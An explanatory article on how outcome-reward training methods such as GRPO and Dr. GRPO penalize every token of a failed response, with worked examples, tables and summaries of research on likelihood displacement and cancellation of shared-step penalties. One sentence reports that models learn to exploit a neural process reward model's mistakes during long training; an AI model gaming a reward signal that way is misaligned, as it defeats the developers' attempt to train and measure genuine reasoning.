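# Penalties on sound early steps in failed responses under outcome reward

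## How outcome reward blames every token of a failed response

Outcome reward is a training signal for language models that depends only on the final answer. The model attempts a question, and a program compares its final answer with the known one and gives the whole attempt one score, usually 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Reinforcement learning then makes the model more likely to produce attempts like those that scored 1 and less likely to produce attempts like the others. Developers use this method to train reasoning in mathematics, programming and other subjects where a program can check the result.

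Mostly correct reasoning can still end in a wrong answer. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) includes two responses to a question equivalent to asking how many prime numbers below 30 are odd. Both responses correctly list the ten primes below 30. The first then lists the odd numbers, finds nine numbers that appear in both lists, and correctly answers 9. The second stops its list of odd numbers at 27, so it misses 29 when it compares the lists and answers 8.

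Outcome reward gives the second response a 0, and the usual training algorithm turns that 0 into a penalty on every token (a word or piece of a word) in the response. The correct list of primes gets the same penalty as the wrong final answer, 8, even though the successful response also contains that list.

### One weight for the whole response

A language model writes each token by computing a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the question and everything written so far, and drawing one according to those probabilities. It stops when it draws an end marker or reaches the length limit. Because the draws are random, the same model can answer 9 on one attempt and 8 on the next. The probability of a complete response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the log-probability of the response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities.

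Training adjusts the model's parameters. For each token there is a gradient of the log-probability, which is the direction in which to move the parameters to make that token more likely in that position. Policy-gradient methods multiply this gradient by a signed weight, the advantage, and add up the results:

update = sum over all tokens of (advantage × gradient of the token's log-probability)

A positive advantage raises the token's probability and a negative one lowers it, but equal advantages can change different tokens' probabilities by different amounts. When the model is already almost certain of a token, the gradient is close to zero, so even a large penalty barely changes that token's probability.

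Ideally the advantage of a token would measure how much that token helped or hurt. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older standard method, trains a second network to estimate the prospects of a response at each position. That network is typically about as large as the model itself. It is also hard to make accurate at every token when only the last one receives a score, as *DeepSeekMath* (2024) pointed out. That paper, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, proposed a cheaper method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). GRPO has no second network. It samples a group of responses to the same question and uses their average reward, the group baseline, as the standard of comparison:

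advantage = (reward of this response − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Every token of the response gets this one number. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) derives the rule from the general theory of policy gradients and shows why it treats all tokens alike. Subtracting a baseline makes the update less noisy without changing its average direction. But when the only reward arrives at the end and the only baseline is an estimate for the whole question, a token's weight doesn't depend on its position. GRPO therefore ranks responses against each other but gives the decisive step, the preamble and the filler within a response the same weight.

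Models still learn even though every token of a failed response is penalized. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero using GRPO with 16 responses per question, rewarding correct final answers and adherence to a set format. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition for strong school mathematicians, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Since the method works, the dispute over blanket penalties is about how much they hinder learning, if at all.

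In the original form of GRPO, the penalty per token depends on response length. GRPO divides each response's contribution by its number of tokens, so each token in a failed response of 1,000 tokens takes a tenth of the penalty it would take in a failed response of 100 tokens. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, argue that this trains models to write longer responses when they are wrong. Their variant, Dr. GRPO, removes the division by length and by the standard deviation. Under both versions, all tokens within a failed response take the same penalty.

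### Failures on easy questions cost the most

With rewards of 1 and 0, the advantage depends only on the share of the group that got the question right. Call that share p. The average reward is then p and the standard deviation is √(p(1−p)), which gives the two weights that appear both in Deng and colleagues and in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025):

right response: (1−p) / √(p(1−p))

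wrong response: −p / √(p(1−p))

The table shows these values for a group of eight. It also shows the penalty under Dr. GRPO, which is −p, and under a raw reward of −1 with no baseline.

| Right answers out of 8 | GRPO, each right response | GRPO, each wrong response | Dr. GRPO, each wrong response | Raw −1 reward, each wrong response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none in the group | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.25 | −1 |
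| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | −0.50 | −1 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | −0.88 | −1 |

A failure on a question that the model nearly always gets right costs more than four times as much as a failure on one it gets right a quarter of the time. The baseline is the reason: a wrong answer falls further below the average when the average is high. Dr. GRPO softens the pattern but keeps it, with a ratio of 3.5 in place of 4.6. (Some implementations compute the standard deviation with the small-sample correction that *SPPO* (2026) includes in its formula, which shrinks all the GRPO figures for a group of eight by about 6%.)

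The heaviest penalty falls on a response whose early steps are likely to be sound. If seven of eight attempts succeed, the eighth probably began much like the others and went wrong late. However, the seven successes receive +0.38 each, for a total of 2.65, exactly the size of the lone failure's penalty, so the rewards and penalty would cancel on an opening that all eight responses share.

Easy questions produce few failures, so they do not dominate training even though each failure is penalized heavily. Summed over the group, the penalties come to 3.46 with two successes, 4 with four and 2.65 with seven. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove the general form in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. Leaving aside length and the usual safeguards on step size, the GRPO update for a question equals the standard deviation of its rewards times the difference between the average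 gradient of the right responses and that of the wrong ones. The standard deviation is largest when the group splits evenly between right and wrong responses.

### When every response fails

If all eight responses are wrong, the average reward is 0, each response's reward equals the average, and no token receives an update. The same happens when all eight are right. These groups are common. A question that the model solves 5% of the time will produce eight straight failures about two times in three. Bay and Yearick calculated that 44% of groups of eight would be all right or all wrong on Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with recorded success rates. The training system *DAPO* (2025) discards such groups and keeps sampling until it has filled the batch with mixed ones.

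So when every response to a question fails, a group baseline puts no penalty on the sound steps in them, while a raw reward penalizes those steps in full. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) analyses a rule that gives every token of a right response +1 and every token of a wrong one −1, without subtracting an average. If the model fails all eight attempts at a question, every token of all eight responses gets −1.

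With GRPO's baseline and division in place, scoring a wrong answer 0 or −1 makes little difference, because the normalization removes the gap between the two scores. Without a baseline, the choice matters a great deal, because a raw score of 0 multiplies the gradient by zero and failed responses drop out of training. Two experiments that both "penalize failures" can therefore treat the same sound step very differently, and the evidence on the subject comes from both kinds of experiment.

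### Sound steps and valuable steps

A reasoning step is sound if it is correct given what precedes it, regardless of the final answer. The list of ten primes is sound, and the first error in that response is the list of odd numbers that ends at 27. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Save the Good Prefix*, call the part before the first error the good prefix. They found that 88% of 3,000 failed responses sampled during training had at least one correct step before the first error, and that the good prefix made up 34% of the steps on average.

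A step's value is the chance that the current model reaches the right answer when it continues from that step. Value can change as the model trains, unlike soundness, which depends only on the mathematics. A correct substitution has almost no value if it leads to an integral that the model cannot do. An arithmetic slip may barely lower the value if the model usually checks its work and catches the error.

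The advantage in a policy gradient is supposed to track changes in value. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model in the failed primes response has a 50% chance of success at the start, 60% after listing the primes, 10% after cutting off the odd numbers at 27, and 0 after writing 8. The changes are +0.1, −0.5 and −0.1, which add up to −0.5, the reward of 0 minus the starting chance of 0.5. A method that could measure each change would reward the list of primes slightly and put most of the blame on the truncated list. GRPO, leaving aside the division by the standard deviation, puts the total of −0.5 on every token. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) decomposes the advantage into these step-by-step changes and proves that the credit for each step is still recovered on average over many sampled responses.

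Researchers can test whether good prefixes are valuable as well as sound by sampling continuations from them. Liu, Yu and colleagues drew 32 responses to each of the 30 questions of AIME 2025, cut the failed ones at the first error, and drew 32 continuations from each good prefix. On 8 of the 30 questions, all 32 original attempts had failed but at least one prefix led to a correct solution. This shows that some of these prefixes could still lead to a correct solution, but it is weaker evidence that they were better than starting afresh, because 32 prefixes with 32 continuations each allow up to 1,024 new tries against the original 32. A model with a 1% chance of success per attempt would usually fail 32 times in a row but would almost certainly succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts.

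To give steps different credit during training, a developer needs a way to score them. A process reward model is a model or procedure that rates each step of a response instead of only the final answer. The score may be meant to measure a step's soundness or its value, and the two can disagree. The idea is older than GRPO. *DeepSeekMath*, which introduced GRPO, warned that a single reward at the end might not be enough for complex mathematics. It described a second version of the algorithm in which a process reward model scores every step and each token's advantage is the sum of the normalized scores from its own step onward. DeepSeek later trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero without such a model because, according to *DeepSeek-R1*, models learn to exploit a neural scorer's mistakes during long training, and retraining the scorer to keep up takes a lot of resources.

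Results also depend on how many tries the test allows. Pass@k is the share of questions for which at least one of k sampled responses is correct. In practice, evaluators draw a larger number n of responses to each question, count the c correct ones, and compute the chance that a random choice of k includes at least one of them, 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 2 correct responses out of 8, a question contributes 0.25 to pass@1 and 0.79 to pass@4. Pass@1 measures how reliably a model succeeds on a single try, while pass@k with a large k comes closer to measuring the range of problems it can solve at all, and a training method can improve one while damaging the other.

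### Three views and where they part

Researchers disagree about what the blanket penalty does. Deng and colleagues argue that it is harmful, because lowering the probability of correct material in failed responses can also hold down the probability of successful responses that contain similar material. The proof in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* supports a second view, that the penalty mostly cancels out, because successes raise the probability of a shared sound step about as much as failures lower it, or more, depending on the step's value. Zhu and colleagues defend penalizing entire failed responses, and got good results from models trained only on their own failures.

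These positions are partly compatible, since a penalty could cancel on average and still do damage in a particular batch. They come into conflict on four points:

- whether the cancellation survives real training, with small groups and with responses that seldom repeat each other word for word;
- where the probability goes when a penalty removes it from a token, since it may move to a better continuation or to a worse one;
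- whether a good strategy that the model still executes badly can lose out to a poorer strategy that it executes reliably;
- whether models end up better when training spares the sound steps.

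## The case that blanket penalties harm sound steps

Critics of blanket penalties observe that most failed responses contain some good work. Penalizing every token discourages that work along with the mistake. Xie, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *CAPO* that GRPO gives the same advantage to a response with one wrong step and to a response that is wrong nearly everywhere. They describe the correct portions of failed responses as "unfairly penalized".

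Deng and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) attribute the harm to penalizing every token in a failed response equally. They would keep most of the penalty and weaken it where it does the most damage.

*Save the Good Prefix* (Liu et al.) describes how blanket penalties could harm sound steps. Suppose a successful and a failed response share their first two steps and diverge at the third. Training on the success raises the probability of the shared steps and training on the failure lowers it, so those steps gain less than they would if training penalized only the mistake.

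Now suppose the failed response took a different approach from the successful one. No successful response in the group shares its opening steps, so nothing offsets the penalty on them, even if a better third step would have led to the right answer. Training then favors the approach that happened to succeed over one that may have been just as promising. If the penalty fell only on the wrong third step, probability would move to other continuations of the same opening, including ones that work.

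Liu and colleagues also argue that outcome reward wastes the correct steps a model takes on hard questions. They represent reasoning as a tree with H layers of steps, in which few paths reach a correct answer. Training on final answers alone requires at least on the order of 2^H/H samples to learn a near-optimal strategy, while rewarding good prefixes requires only on the order of H. With 20 layers, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, that is about 52,000 samples compared with 20. The result concerns missing rewards more than misplaced penalties, because GRPO makes no update when every response fails.

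### How often training penalizes sound steps

Liu and colleagues collected responses from Qwen3-4B-Base, a four-billion-parameter model, during its first three passes through a set of mathematics questions. Of the failed responses, 88% had a correct step before the first error, and the correct opening portion averaged 34% of the response.

To locate errors, Liu and colleagues prompted Qwen3-4B-Base to number its steps and scored each step with a process reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. They treated the first step with a score below 0.8 as the first error. They chose this cutoff using ProcessBench, a benchmark that gives the location of the first wrong step in each solution. They also compared the labels on 300 of their own training responses with the judgments of OpenAI's o1, which was given the correct answers.

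| Step chosen by the process reward model | 1,700 failed solutions in ProcessBench | 300 training responses, compared with o1 |
|---|---|---|
| The same step | 63.2% | 60.3% |
| An earlier step | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| A later step | 7.3% | 9.3% |
| No error found | 4.5% | 3.3% |

(The last column falls short of 100% because o1 gave no readable verdict on six responses.)

The labeled step is wrong more than a third of the time, but it is too early about three times as often as too late, so the true length of the good prefix is more likely above 34% than below it. The measure also leaves out sound steps after the first error. In the failed response about odd primes, for example, the model cuts one list short, then correctly compares its two lists and counts eight shared numbers.

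The 88% figure is less striking than it looks because it counts any response with at least one correct step, and an opening step may do little more than restate the question. The sample also includes only responses with numbered steps from one model.

In *Negative Advantage Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) looked for the same problem in search agents, models that answer questions by querying a search engine, reading the results and deciding what to look up next. To find out where a film's director was born, for example, an agent has to look up the director and then the birthplace. If it finds the right director but the wrong birthplace, GRPO penalizes both searches.

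Wu and colleagues had no answer key for individual searches, so they compared them with searches from the agent's own correct responses. They sampled five responses to each question and scored each final answer from 0 to 1 by its word overlap with the known answer. A response counted as correct if it scored at least 0.7 and none of the other four scored higher. A search in a penalized response counted as likely correct if every document it returned also appeared in the search results of a correct response.

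For Qwen2.5-7B, 43.97% of the penalized search steps passed this test. The share was higher in early search rounds, since a response can start with a good search and still make mistakes later.

A successful response can also retrieve documents that contribute nothing to its answer. Wu and colleagues therefore checked by hand whether 100 of the searches with full marks had brought the agent closer to the answer, and judged 89 of them helpful. DeepSeek-V3.2, a large language model given the same instructions, rated 83% helpful. Each search returned three documents. Among searches that fell short of full marks, the model rated 59% helpful when two documents matched, 39% when one did and 17% when none did.

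So the test misses many useful searches and passes some useless ones. If DeepSeek-V3.2's ratings hold for penalized searches, at least 46% of them were helpful, slightly more than the share that passed the test. The test also can't identify any useful searches when a question has no correct response to compare with, as happened in 25% to 30% of groups during most of training. Searches in those groups can still be penalized, because responses earn partial marks for word overlap and some score below the group's average.

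Liu and colleagues measured whether steps were sound, while a "helpful" search is closer to one with high value. By either measure, blanket penalties fall on a lot of good work. But good work can also be rewarded when it appears in a successful response. A search can pass Wu and colleagues' test only if successful responses retrieved the same documents, so the steps they count as wrongly penalized are the ones most likely to have a rewarded counterpart. The harm depends on the net effect of these penalties and rewards.

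### How a penalty reaches other responses

To hold back correct reasoning, a penalty on a failed response has to lower the probability of tokens in other responses. It can do this because one set of parameters produces every response, so an update for one token changes the probabilities of others. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL*, derive the size of the effect, building on the approach of Deng and colleagues. ("Critic-free" methods are those that, like GRPO, have no second network.)

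Let token k belong to a failed response and token j to a successful one. Each has its own gradient, g. The update for k moves the parameters a small step along its gradient, multiplied by its advantage. For a short movement, the log-probability of j changes by approximately the dot product of its own gradient with that movement. (A dot product multiplies the matching entries of two lists of numbers and adds up the results. It is positive when the lists point in broadly the same direction.) This gives:

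change in log-probability of j ≈ step size × advantage of k × (g_j · g_k)

Adding up these effects over every token in the batch, including j itself, gives the total change in j.

A full gradient has an entry for every parameter in the model, so both groups simplify by looking only at the final layer. By that point the network has condensed the question and everything written so far into a list of numbers, the hidden state h. The final layer multiplies h by a matrix to produce a score for each token in the vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities.

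In this layer, the gradient for a token is the product of the hidden state and the prediction error, r. The prediction error has one entry for every token in the vocabulary. For the token that the response actually contains, the entry is 1 minus its probability, and for every other token it is 0 minus its probability. The dot product of two gradients then splits into two factors:

g_j · g_k = (h_j · h_k) × (r_j · r_k)

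The effect of k on j is therefore the product of the step size, the advantage of k, the similarity of their hidden states, and the similarity of their prediction errors.

The two responses about odd primes show how a penalty can help or harm. After 27, the failed response closes its list with a bracket, while the successful one continues with a comma and 29. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in both responses the model gives the comma a probability of 0.6, the bracket 0.3 and some third token 0.1, and that the hidden states are similar. The prediction error is (0.4, −0.3, −0.1) for the successful response's comma and (−0.6, 0.7, −0.1) for the failed response's bracket, and their dot product is −0.44. The bracket's advantage is also negative, so multiplying it by the dot product gives a positive number, which means that penalizing the bracket makes the comma more likely in the successful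 response.

At an earlier place in the list, both responses write a comma, and the probabilities are the same as before. The two prediction errors are identical and their dot product is 0.26, so the penalty on the failed response makes the comma less likely in the successful one. Under the same formula, a penalty is useful at the mistake and harmful on the sound text before it.

The effect is much stronger when the model is unsure of the token. If two responses contain the same token, with probabilities p and q, the similarity of their prediction errors is at least (1−p)(1−q). (Cheng and colleagues leave out the small amount added by overlap between the probabilities of the other tokens.) This minimum is 0.25 when both probabilities are 0.5, but only 0.0001 when both are 0.99. Penalizing a word at which the model is choosing what to do next therefore affects other responses much more than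 penalizing the digits of a routine sum, which has almost no effect.

Looking only at the final layer is a rough approximation. Cheng and colleagues compared ordinary GRPO updates with updates to the final layer alone, and about 70% of tokens moved in the same direction under both. They also tested the main prediction on the full model by leaving selected tokens out of an update and measuring how another token's probability changed. When the omitted tokens were identical to that token and the model had been unsure of them, the token's probability fell in 75% of cases, compared with 50% when the omitted tokens were random. They ran this test with plain gradient descent because the first step of the usual optimizer, Adam, largely ignores the size of each gradient. The effect could therefore be stronger or weaker in ordinary training.

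### Likelihood displacement in GRPO

Deng and colleagues add up these effects over all pairs of tokens to find out what a GRPO update does to a whole correct response. In simplified form, their result is:

rise in log-probability of a correct response = (reward size × overlap with successful responses) − (penalty size × overlap with failed responses) + other terms

Overlap is hidden-state similarity times prediction-error similarity, summed over every pair of tokens. The reward and penalty sizes are GRPO's usual weights for right and wrong responses. When failed responses overlap strongly with a correct one, the negative term grows, and the correct response gains little probability or even loses some.

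Deng and colleagues call this outcome lazy likelihood displacement. By their definition, it occurs when training fails to raise the log-probability of a correct response by at least ε, a small constant that can be zero. When ε is positive, a response can count as displaced even if it has become slightly more likely.

Researchers already knew of likelihood displacement from Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method that trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. One proposed fix for DPO was to train on fresh samples from the model itself. GRPO already does this, but Deng and colleagues found that the problem still occurs.

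The proof relies on strong simplifications. It treats the hidden state at each point in a response as freely adjustable, and it assumes that no two responses begin with the same token. Even the paper's own pair of responses about odd primes breaks the second assumption, since both begin with "To determine". Responses with identical openings have identical hidden states until they diverge, and rewards and penalties offset each other most directly in that shared opening. The theorem excludes this case and applies to similar material in different contexts, such as two solutions that use the same words in a different order.

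The theorem also leaves out the "other terms", one of which always raises the probability of the correct response. The formula is therefore better for ranking questions by how little their correct responses should gain in probability than for predicting whether a particular response will become less likely.

### Measuring the effect of a single update

Deng and colleagues then measured displacement one question at a time. They tested Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH, a collection of competition problems, and a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on past AIME questions. Each model wrote eight responses to each question, and the researchers kept only questions with both correct and incorrect responses. For each of these, they made a single GRPO update using the eight responses and recorded the average change in the log-probability of the correct ones. They restored the model's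 original parameters before the next question so that earlier updates wouldn't affect the measurement.

The update directly rewards correct responses, so they should become more likely. With the DeepSeek model, they became less likely on a significant portion of the questions. With the two Qwen models, their likelihood changed only slightly on many questions. The researchers then repeated the updates with all negative advantages set to zero, so that the model learned only from correct responses. The gains were generally much larger, and many of the questions that had gained least under GRPO gained several times as much.

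The questions with the smallest gains tended to have failed responses that were nearly right. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the worst-affected question asked how many times the graph of a quadratic function f(x) intersects the graphs of −f(x) and f(−x). The answer was ten times the first count plus the second. The failed response found both intersections with −f(x) but missed the one with f(−x), at x = 0, so it answered 20 instead of 21.

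Some of the penalized responses had even solved the problem. In the DeepSeek model's worst case, a question about a ten-button lock, the response reached the correct answer several times but kept rechecking until it hit the length limit. One failed response from the smallest Qwen model gave the right answer in the wrong format.

A few examples could be unrepresentative, so Deng and colleagues also tested whether their formula could identify the affected questions. They scored each question by subtracting the reward part of the formula from the penalty part, then compared the ten questions with the highest scores to the ten with the smallest gains in log-probability. For the DeepSeek model, with 57 questions, the two lists overlapped by 50%, against 17.5% for a random ranking. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, with 47 questions, they overlapped by 60%, against 21.3%. Two unrelated rankings would agree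 this closely about 1% of the time for DeepSeek and 0.3% for Qwen. When each list included 15 questions instead of ten, the overlap was about 75% for both models.

The formula therefore has predictive power, although it leaves out several terms. Some of the agreement could come from response length, because both the score and the change in log-probability are sums over tokens. The score also combines rewards with penalties, so the test does not isolate the effect of the penalties.

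Deng and colleagues used a formula to estimate how much the penalty on each token of a failed response holds back the correct responses. In a failed response about odd primes, words such as "odd", "prime" and "intersection" scored high. When they removed the penalty from high-scoring tokens, the correct responses gained more on every question than they had under GRPO. Removing it from the same number of randomly chosen tokens helped only modestly. This suggests that the choice of tokens matters as well as the total penalty, though the evidence that high-scoring tokens belong to sound steps comes from examples.

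But penalties on failed responses sometimes help correct ones. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the correct responses to some questions gained less probability when the update left out the failed responses. This can happen because penalizing a wrong continuation can raise the probability of the right one, as with the bracket in the list of odd numbers. Deng and colleagues suggest that penalties may also shift probability toward correct responses that were already likely.

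Dropping the penalties altogether also made the trained model slightly worse. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 41.1% on five mathematics benchmarks after ordinary GRPO training and 39.8% after training with the negative advantages set to zero. The 1.3-point loss is small compared with the 22 points that GRPO added to the original model's score, and half of it comes from one of the 30 questions on AIME 2024.

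Even so, the result counts against treating likelihood displacement as harm in itself. Removing the penalties made many correct responses more likely after an update, but the model trained this way did no better on new questions. A model can become more likely to repeat the successes it has just sampled without getting better at mathematics. This is why Deng and colleagues propose weakening the penalty on selected tokens instead of removing it, and why the remedies from Liu, Wu and Xie and their colleagues also still penalize mistakes.

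## The case that penalties on shared steps cancel out

A correct list of primes receives a penalty when it appears in a failed response and a reward when it appears in a successful one. If the list helps, responses that contain it should succeed more often than responses without it, and the rewards should outweigh the penalties. The cancellation argument is therefore about the total over every response that contains a step.

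### The average update on a step

Suppose the model reaches the same point in a solution 100 times. It takes step A 80 times, and 48 of those responses (60%) succeed. It takes step B the other 20 times, and 2 of those responses (10%) succeed. Half of the 100 responses succeed, so the baseline is 0.5, and each success has a weight of +0.5 and each failure a weight of −0.5.

Step A receives 48 rewards and 32 penalties of 0.5 each, for a total of +8, or +0.1 per use. Step B receives 2 rewards and 18 penalties of the same size, for a total of −8, or −0.4 per use. Step A still becomes more likely, even though training penalizes it in full 32 times.

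The +0.1 is the value of step A, 0.6, minus the average value at that point, 0.5. The same rule holds for any step:

average weight on a step = value of the step − average value of the steps the model might take there

GRPO has no estimate of the success rate at each point in a response, so it subtracts the success rate for the whole question, which might be 0.3. Step A then averages +0.3 per use and step B −0.2. Both figures are 0.2 higher than before, but the average update stays the same. The model takes step A 80% of the time and step B 20% of the time, so the extra 0.2 pushes each step up in proportion to its current probability. These pushes cancel out because the probabilities must add up to 1.

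Mishra and colleagues include the short proof. In symbols, with π(a) for the probability of step a and ∇ for the gradient:

sum over a of π(a) × ∇log π(a) = sum over a of ∇π(a) = ∇1 = 0

Any baseline cancels out in this way as long as it doesn't depend on which step the model takes. A baseline of 0 gives failed responses zero weight, so the model learns only from successes. If the baseline is 1, successful responses have zero weight and the model learns only from failures, with step A averaging −0.4 per use and step B −0.9. Step A still becomes more likely at the expense of step B, because a step that receives only penalties can gain probability when its alternatives receive heavier ones on average.

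So on average, the penalty on a sound step does no damage by itself. But that average is over unlimited fresh samples from one fixed model, while real training uses small batches and changes the model after each one. The choice of baseline affects how noisy those updates are. Mishra and colleagues derive the rule above and still call GRPO's uniform credit a failure, because one can't tell from a single response which of its tokens made the difference.

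The rule also protects valuable steps, which are not always sound. Suppose the model solves a question half the time. A correct substitution leads to the right answer 30% of the time, while an alternative with an arithmetic slip leads to it 40% of the time, because the model usually corrects the slip. Their average weights under GRPO are −0.2 and −0.1, so training makes the slip more likely relative to the correct substitution.

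If training removed the penalty from sound steps, the substitution's average weight would be 0.3 × 0.5, or +0.15, and it would gain relative to the slip instead. The change would therefore favor correct reasoning even where an error currently gives the model a better chance of the right answer. Where all the alternatives are sound, it would only shrink the differences between them.

### GRPO's baseline

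GRPO's baseline does depend slightly on the step the model takes, because the group average includes the response's own reward. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, show that this changes only the size of the update. Subtracting the average of the whole group gives the same result as subtracting the average of the other responses and multiplying by (G−1)/G, where G is the group size. A lone success in a group of eight gets 7/8 where it would otherwise get 1, and every other weight shrinks by the same factor. (This analysis leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which rescales all the weights in a group equally.)

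Zhou and colleagues also compare GRPO with an ideal version that knows the model's true success rate on each question. For a single question, the error of the ideal update shrinks in proportion to 1/G, where G is the group size. GRPO has an additional error that shrinks in proportion to 1/G², so it matters less as groups grow. Zhou and colleagues consider this additional error negligible at 64 responses, the number DeepSeek used for *DeepSeekMath*. Relative to the ideal update's error, it is eight times as large with eight responses as with 64. Even the ideal version gives all the tokens of a response the same weight, so it too can assign credit to individual steps only by averaging over many responses.

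The same work includes a formula that makes the cancellation easy to see. GRPO's update for a question, again without the division, is proportional to an average over all pairs of responses, and each pair contributes:

½ × (gradient of first response − gradient of second response) × (reward of first − reward of second)

A pair of responses contributes nothing to the update if both succeed or both fail. If one succeeds and the other fails, the update subtracts the failed response's gradient from the successful one's. When both begin with the same tokens, their gradients on those tokens are identical and cancel exactly. In the two responses about odd primes, the gradients cancel on everything before the first word that differs.

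### One group of eight

In a group with success rate p, each success has a weight of 1−p and each failure −p. Suppose that n responses share a prefix and that a share q of them succeed. Adding up the weights on that prefix gives:

nq(1−p) − n(1−q)p = n(q−p)

The prefix gains if the responses that contain it succeed more often than the group as a whole.

Suppose the model answers the question about odd primes eight times and gets it right four times. All eight responses open with the same list of primes, word for word. Four then start listing the odd numbers, and three of these succeed. Three others start checking the primes one at a time, and one of these succeeds. The last response guesses and fails.

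| Text | Responses containing it (n) | Successes | Total reward | Total penalty | Net weight, n(q−p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of primes | 8 | 4 | +2.0 | −2.0 | 0 |
| Start of the list of odd numbers | 4 | 3 | +1.5 | −0.5 | +1.0 |
| Start of the one-by-one check | 3 | 1 | +0.5 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| Guess | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

(The original GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, here 0.5, which doubles every figure in the last three columns.)

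The penalties from the four failures cancel the rewards from the four successes, so they have no net direct effect on the list of primes. The list of odd numbers becomes more likely, although one of the responses that contain it failed. The one-by-one check becomes less likely, although it led to a right answer once.

That loss could be a mistake. Even if the one-by-one check leads to the right answer 60% of the time, three attempts will produce at most one success about 35% of the time. These errors average out over many groups, but they affect the update from a single group.

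Penalties do not cancel on text that only one response contains. The failed response in the second row shares the start of its list with three successes, but every token from the first word that differs takes the full penalty of −0.5. If the difference begins with a correct step phrased another way, the penalty applies to that step as well as to the later error.

### A hidden process reward model

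Critics of the blanket penalty want training to score individual steps. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, prove that GRPO already does this wherever responses share a prefix. It scores a shared step by the average reward of the responses that share it, which estimates the step's value.

In the group of eight, the failed response that lists odd numbers has three parts:

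- the list of primes, shared by all eight responses, scores 4/8, or 0.5;
- the start of the list of odd numbers, shared by four, scores 3/4, or 0.75;
- the rest, which no other response contains, scores 0.

Subtracting the group's average of 0.5 gives weights of 0, +0.25 and −0.5. GRPO nominally gives this response a weight of −0.5 throughout, but the two sets of weights produce the same total update across all eight responses.

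The proof works because a model computes a token's probability from the text before it. If several responses are identical up to and including a token, that token has the same probability and the same gradient in each of them. The update multiplies that gradient by the sum of the responses' advantages. Replacing each advantage with their average leaves the sum unchanged. That average equals the difference between the hidden step score and the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Sullivan and Koller arrange the responses in a tree that branches wherever they diverge, apply this replacement to every branch, and recover the full GRPO update.

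The theorem requires every token in the group to count equally, as in the token-level loss that *DAPO* introduced. The original GRPO breaks this condition by dividing each response's loss by its length, so a shared opening can receive a much larger penalty from a short failed response than reward from a long successful one. Sullivan and Koller point out that common training software now uses the token-level loss.

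The theorem also assumes one update per batch. Many systems reuse a batch for several updates and apply clipping, which stops pushing a token once its probability has moved too far in the direction of its advantage. If a shared token's probability has already risen past the limit, clipping removes its rewards from later updates but leaves its penalties.

Under these conditions the result is exact, but it only redescribes GRPO's update, which may still be poor. A score based on two or three responses is a very rough estimate of value. If no other response shares a step's text, the step's score is just the outcome of its response. Nearly all the groups in Sullivan and Koller's training runs had some shared prefixes, but the theorem's practical importance depends on how much text those prefixes cover. Sullivan and Koller also consider the hidden scores flawed, because the scores can make the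 opening of the best response in a group less likely.

The hidden scores require no extra sampling, since they use responses that GRPO has already generated. A developer could get better estimates by sampling new continuations from each step. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* that this made each update 1.56 times as efficient as ordinary GRPO's for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, but left the model 14.3 percentage points behind the GRPO-trained one when both methods generated the same number of tokens.

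### Words shared without a shared opening

Two responses can diverge at the third word and still use many of the same words later, in the same reasoning. The theorem about shared prefixes doesn't cover these later words, because the text before them differs. Cheng and colleagues argue that rewards and penalties on these words also offset each other, though less exactly.

The researchers first recorded the log-probability of every token before and after individual GRPO updates. The models were Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base, trained on mathematics with eight responses to each question. Nearly half of the tokens moved against their own advantage, becoming less likely in successful responses or more likely in failed ones. Successful and failed responses had almost the same proportions of rising and falling tokens, and the average sizes of the changes were similar.

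Cheng and colleagues call this token flipping. It largely disappeared when they removed the failed responses from the update, so it comes from the interaction between successes and failures. This is strong evidence that a penalty doesn't always lower the probability of the tokens it applies to, but it doesn't show that the flips are useful. The threshold for counting them was also low, since any change in log-probability greater than one millionth counted as a rise or a fall. And each update combined 256 responses to many different questions, so some of the change in a token's probability may have come from unrelated problems.

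The previous section's formula for the effect of one token on another explains this. Cheng and colleagues measured its two similarity factors on sampled tokens. Hidden states were generally similar, even between different tokens, but prediction errors had almost nothing in common unless the two tokens were the same. The combined effect was strongest when the model had been unsure of both. Most pairs of tokens in a batch therefore barely affect each other, and the strong effects are between copies of a token the model was unsure of.

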